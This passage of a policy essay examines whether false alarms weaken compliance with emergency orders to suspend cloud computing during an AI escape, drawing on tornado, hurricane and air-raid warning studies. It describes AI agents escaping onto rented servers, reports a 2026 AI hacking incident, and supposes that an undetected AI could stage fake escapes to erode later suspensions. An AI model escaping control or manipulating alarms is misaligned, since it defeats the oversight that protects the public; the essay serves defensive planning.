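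## Whether false alarms weaken later compliance

Compensation can cover the losses from a false alarm, but companies might still refuse the next order. The cry-wolf effect is the claim that false alarms make people, companies and governments less likely to obey the next warning, or slower to obey it. If the claim is true, a needless suspension also weakens later compliance, and nobody notices this until a real threat arrives.

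Slow compliance can be almost as bad as refusal. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance each hour of moving beyond reach, and after false alarms, cloud providers that used to act immediately spend ten hours having lawyers review the order. A suspension that would have averted 90% of the loss if carried out immediately would then avert only 31%.

### What people count as a false alarm

A near miss is a real threat that does little or no harm, such as an agent that escapes onto rented servers and then crashes. A suspension might have been justified in that case, but staff at a clinic that lost a day's work to it may remember only that nothing happened.

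Official statistics can blur the same distinction. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, even if one touches down just outside the area. By that measure, about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked 804 people what a false alarm was (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). About 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause. Another 7% thought of a test or a faulty siren.

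The recorded false alarm ratio also differs from the one people perceive. Most areas in the study had recorded ratios above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10. After adjustment for other factors, a county's recorded ratio did not predict its residents' ratings. An authority could therefore improve its record without residents noticing, or lose their trust while its record stayed the same.

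### What people did after false storm warnings

The largest reported effect is on tornado casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analyzed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. When an area's false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant detecting fewer tornadoes. But casualty figures don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it.

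Trainor and colleagues measured behavior more directly, telephoning households within a month of 17 weather events to ask what they had done. Where a county's recorded false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, households had 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. The ratio people perceived did not predict action, which makes the link with the recorded ratio hard to explain. People may learn from experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Only 11% of sampled households responded, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

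*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a large regional survey in which people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less. Those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed about 4,100 people in 12 southeastern states and found no such effect. Neither the recorded false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted who took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the ratio averaged about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. The survey included few people who were used to accurate warnings, so it could easily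 have missed an effect.

Evidence from hurricanes gives more reassurance that people will comply after a false alarm than that they will still trust the warnings. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 coastal residents less than two weeks after Fran. About 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the first false alarm may still have made some people less willing to leave. But 76% made the same choice both times, and only a few of those who planned to stay next time mentioned false alarms.

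The officials' credibility did suffer, according to Dow. Residents relied heavily on the Weather Channel and rarely named the governor's office as their most reliable source. Nearly half said their next decision would depend on circumstances, but fewer than 2% of them mentioned official orders. People kept leaving partly because they could follow the storm for themselves. Cloud providers could not track an escaped AI in the same way if an authority kept its evidence secret.

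### Experiments and air-raid alerts

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control how often a warning is wrong. Psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* describes experiments in which volunteers waited for an electric shock that the experimenter then cancelled. When the experimenter repeated the threat, the volunteers showed weaker physical signs of fear, such as changes in heart rate. These signs are not a direct measure of compliance, though, because a frightened person may still ignore a warning.

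In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play managers deciding whether to salt roads, with advice from a computer program that was often wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that raising the program's false alarm ratio from 64% to 68% made participants less likely to follow its advice, an effect LeClerc and Joslyn considered moderate. A slight reduction in the ratio made no significant difference. Participants also made worse decisions at the lowest ratio, perhaps because the program then missed many icy nights.

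Alarms can also lose their effect without being wrong. Wright, Van Dijcke and Polyak, in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023), used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how people responded to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. Civilians moved quickly to shelter at first but responded less as the war went on. According to *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, a version of the same study, neither changes in the alerts' accuracy nor people finding better ways to shelter could explain the decline. The response was weakest when people had lived under a state of emergency for a long time. Wright and his colleagues estimated that the public's response had avoided 35% to 45% of casualties, and that a sustained response could have prevented another 8% to 15% in the later periods.

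This is alarm fatigue, but not necessarily a cry-wolf effect, because frequency and exhaustion seem to matter more than false alarms. *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020) similarly argues that evacuations can be so tiring that people don't want to repeat them, even if they believe the next warning. If mass suspensions worked the same way, even justified ones could weaken compliance if there were several in a year.

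People may respond less to a later message for reasons other than fatigue. During the wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024, the first text alerts cut the number of connected phones by 80% within an hour and a half, and later messages had less effect, according to *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*. Presumably, many of the people who would have obeyed the later messages had already left.

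### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things (deaths, remembered actions, stated intentions and phone movements) and studied different kinds of error. South Carolina residents had two near misses from storms that anyone could see on television, while the students in the salting game had only a program that was often wrong.

How disruptive it is to obey also matters. A family can shelter from a tornado for half an hour with almost no disruption, so it may tolerate many false alarms. Evacuating a coast is much more disruptive. The evacuation for Bertha caused a large traffic jam on the only road off Hilton Head, and some residents later told Dow that they had delayed leaving because of congestion. A week without the cloud would be far more disruptive for a company than either of these is for a family.

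*False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) reasonably interprets this mixed evidence as showing that one false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened, but that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time. There is only weak evidence that a single false alarm greatly reduces compliance. There is better evidence that a long run of them reduces it, although estimates of how much vary widely.

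### How lost compliance changes the threshold

The ordinary cost-loss rule assumes that people's compliance does not depend on when an authority chooses to warn them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) changes that assumption, starting with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 by answering a cry, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his cries could then be false. Villagers who understood this calculation would keep coming, but those in the fable stop after two or three false alarms.

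Call the probability at which an authority issues a warning *t*, and the share of people who obey *q*. A higher *t* means fewer false alarms, so *q* should rise with it. In the simplest version of the model, *q* equals *t*, all forecast probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, and protection costs almost nothing. The share of the expected loss that warnings avert is then:

*t* × (1 − *t*²)

The share of losses averted depends on how many people obey warnings and how many losses are preceded by one. With a warning threshold of 10%, warnings come before almost every loss but hardly anyone obeys, so they avert about 10% of losses. With a threshold of 90%, most people obey but most losses come without warning, and 17% are averted. The best threshold is about 58%, which averts 38%. The ordinary rule would recommend warning at almost any probability, because protection costs so little. Roulston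 and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

A more general version uses *q* = *t*<sup>λ</sup>, where λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is zero, everyone always obeys. Raising the threshold helps most when people are mildly intolerant and confident forecasts are common. In one such case, where protection costs 1% of the loss, warning at 30% instead of 1% cuts total costs by more than half. But if people are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, choosing the best threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings.

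An AI emergency is probably closer to the second case, at least in that officials would rarely be confident. They might therefore gain little by demanding stronger evidence just to protect their reputation, and more by making companies more tolerant of false alarms. But nobody has measured λ for cloud companies, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the relationship between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood even for weather.

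### Three false alarms and then a real one

A simpler example tracks participation over successive alarms. Suppose every provider obeys the first order, and each false alarm cuts participation by a tenth. Suppose also that a suspension works only if providers with at least 80% of cloud capacity join, because otherwise the AI could survive on the remaining capacity. These numbers are invented. The last two columns use the earlier example, in which an alarm has a 0.94% chance of being genuine after one signal and 16% after two.

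| False alarms so far | Participation at the next alarm | Chance of no real threat so far, suspending on one signal | Chance of no real threat so far, suspending on two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 84% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 71% |
| 3 | 73%: the suspension fails | 97% | 59% |

If officials suspend computing after a single signal, they will almost certainly have lost the cooperation they need by the time the first real threat arrives. Waiting for a second signal lowers that risk, but there is still a 59% chance that the first three suspensions are false alarms and the fourth fails.

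Saving the last workable suspension after two false alarms makes sense only if officials expect a better-supported alarm later. If a suspension would avert 90% of a $10 trillion loss, acting on two signals has an expected net benefit of about $1.4 trillion, however many false alarms came before. Officials would gain nothing by ignoring a two-signal alarm to wait for another, because acting on the next one would bring no greater benefit. Acting on a single signal has an expected net benefit of only $34.7 billion, so officials should not use their last workable suspension on it if a two-signal alarm is reasonably likely later.

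The example assumes that lost cooperation never returns. If half of it returned before each new alarm, participation would settle at about 91% and suspensions would keep working. Trainor and colleagues say more research is needed on how long the effect of a false alarm lasts. The duration matters a lot here because mass suspensions might be years apart.

### Cloud companies and governments

Participation by cloud companies would fall in large steps, rather than gradually as it might among thousands of households. AWS alone had roughly 30% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, so if it refused an order, participation could drop from 100% to about 70% at once. Officials would need to know whether particular companies would obey, and they could learn little about that from the average effect in a survey of families.

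Companies also keep records, which could make them less forgiving of false alarms than households are. Tornado survey respondents greatly underestimated how many warnings had been false, but a cloud provider's lawyers would have the date, cost and outcome of every suspension, so the company's estimate would be much closer to the recorded rate. A false alarm would give those lawyers evidence for challenging the next order in court.

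A legal duty to obey would prevent some open refusals, but not deliberate slowness, which competition makes more likely. If one provider obeyed promptly during a false alarm and lost customers to another that stalled, both would have a reason to stall next time, even if they believed the warning. Their slower compliance would look like a cry-wolf effect even though competition caused it.

False alarms may weaken compliance less when professionals can check a warning for themselves. Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues examined 497 automatic warnings of possible collisions at five air traffic control facilities in *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* (2009). Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more real alerts or react to them more slowly. They were watching the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert sounded. Cloud engineers could similarly check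 a warning if it gave them network addresses and program files to search for. If they received only an order, they would have to judge it by the authority's past record.

People who monitor industrial alarms often respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false ones, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Designers set alarms to sound at the slightest irregularity to avoid missing a critical event, so most of the alarms are false. A cloud provider's night staff could also become slow to respond, or stop responding, after dismissing a hundred harmless alerts about AI agents, long before any suspension.

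Governments may remember mistakes longer than companies do, as some American allies remembered the errors over Iraq almost two decades later. But rules and routines can keep organizations responding to alarms after individuals tire of them. Ukraine had 74,768 air-raid alerts between February 2022 and January 2026, according to Texty.org.ua. *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv* (Zoh, Kelm and Garasym, 2026) found that frequent alerts in late August 2026 still broke up the working day and brought the city to a standstill.

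An enemy could use false alarms to weaken later compliance. *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred* (Averre, 2026) reports that on November 1, 2026, hackers sent 122 false alerts in seven minutes, including warnings of radiation and a nuclear attack, through an app that more than 6.6 million Ukrainians rely on. Some loudspeakers in the Lviv region also broadcast a false radiation alert. Hours later, users of a Russian government app received false nuclear warnings. Nobody has established who was responsible. Someone planning to release a dangerous AI could stage several fake escapes first, and an AI already running undetected could do the same. Officials should therefore investigate a series of false alarms as a possible attack rather than assume that their detectors are faulty.

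### Incidents that end without a catastrophe

AI warnings could lose credibility even if no authority ever orders a mistaken suspension. If several AI systems escape, cause modest damage and then stop, people may conclude that experts exaggerated the danger. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found in 2011 that people who learned about earlier near misses from hurricanes were less likely to buy flood insurance, apparently because they mistook good luck for safety.

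There is little sign that compliance weakened after the incidents of 2026. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, write that people had dismissed earlier warnings as hypothetical or alarmist, and quote experts who hoped the break-in at Hugging Face would change that. By the end of the year Congress had several AI bills before it and California had sued OpenAI, so the first large incident seems to have raised concern. A fifth or tenth incident might not, especially if each ended with a company announcing better safeguards.

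Kahn and Forlini also note that many people see AI companies' own warnings as marketing. A provider might discount an urgent request from an AI company for that reason, even if no earlier warning had been false.

Even a successful suspension could reduce later compliance, because the people it disrupted may see it as a false alarm. In the invented example, participation would then fall after justified suspensions as well as mistaken ones, unless investigators could show people what they had found.

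But an authority that stays silent to protect its credibility risks damaging it more than a false alarm would. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts the 1976 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano with failures to warn before deadly eruptions elsewhere, including Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985. No major eruption followed at La Soufrière, and scientists argued bitterly over the case at the time, but later observers judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn drew lasting criticism.

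### Repairing compliance

The best-supported remedy is to give a probability along with the instruction. In the salting game, adding the chance of frost to the advice improved both compliance and decisions more than making false alarms slightly rarer did. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found that recommendations without probabilities were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, and that a recommendation with a probability worked best. An authority might tell providers that there was a 16% chance of a real threat, so about five in six such alarms would be false, but that they should suspend anyway because a real threat could be catastrophic. If nothing happened, nobody could fairly say that the authority had predicted a disaster.

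Some people would call a warning a false alarm if no threat appeared, even if the warning had given only a low probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers hear a 5% warning, find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist. Cloud companies employ people who understand probabilities, so they might do better than the villagers, but the politicians and customers pressuring them might not. A provider given a low probability might also be tempted to keep running, so the instruction to suspend computing has to be clear.

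Explaining mistakes also seems worthwhile. Mackie concludes that people are more willing to accept further false alarms or near misses if they receive information after one. Even if officials never learned whether an alarm was false, they could publish what they had seen, what they had checked and what remained uncertain. According to Bolton and Katok, explanations are not a substitute for probabilities, so officials should not rely on a good explanation to make up for an order that gives no probability.

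Published reviews might help preserve compliance by establishing whether an event was a near miss or a baseless alarm. People may forgive officials who they believe had good cause, but a third of Trainor's respondents already thought of false alarms as unjustified. A review that took a year would be too late if the next alarm came in a month.

Compensating companies for their losses would reduce the cost of obeying a warning that may be false, though it wouldn't make the warning more believable. Cost could matter more to companies than credibility, since a provider might believe there is a 16% chance that the threat is real and still refuse to lose a billion dollars by suspending its computing. Prompt payment after the first false alarm would also show companies that the government would keep its promise to pay after the second.

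Drills are promising, but the evidence for them is thin. *VigiFlood* (2020) tested a training game about flood alerts on people in a French flood zone. Before playing, about 18% said they were less vigilant after a false alert. After playing, the share who intended always to be vigilant rose from 59% to 68%. If the sample was about 34 people, as the percentages suggest, that rise amounts to only three people. The study also measured intentions rather than behavior during a flood.

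Too many drills could add to the fatigue they are meant to prevent, and some people already count tests as false alarms. Officials should label drills clearly and keep most of them small, for example by asking each cloud provider to throttle a few accounts and then restore them. They could also measure how many providers responded and how quickly. Repeating the drill after a false alarm would give direct evidence of whether providers had become slower to comply.
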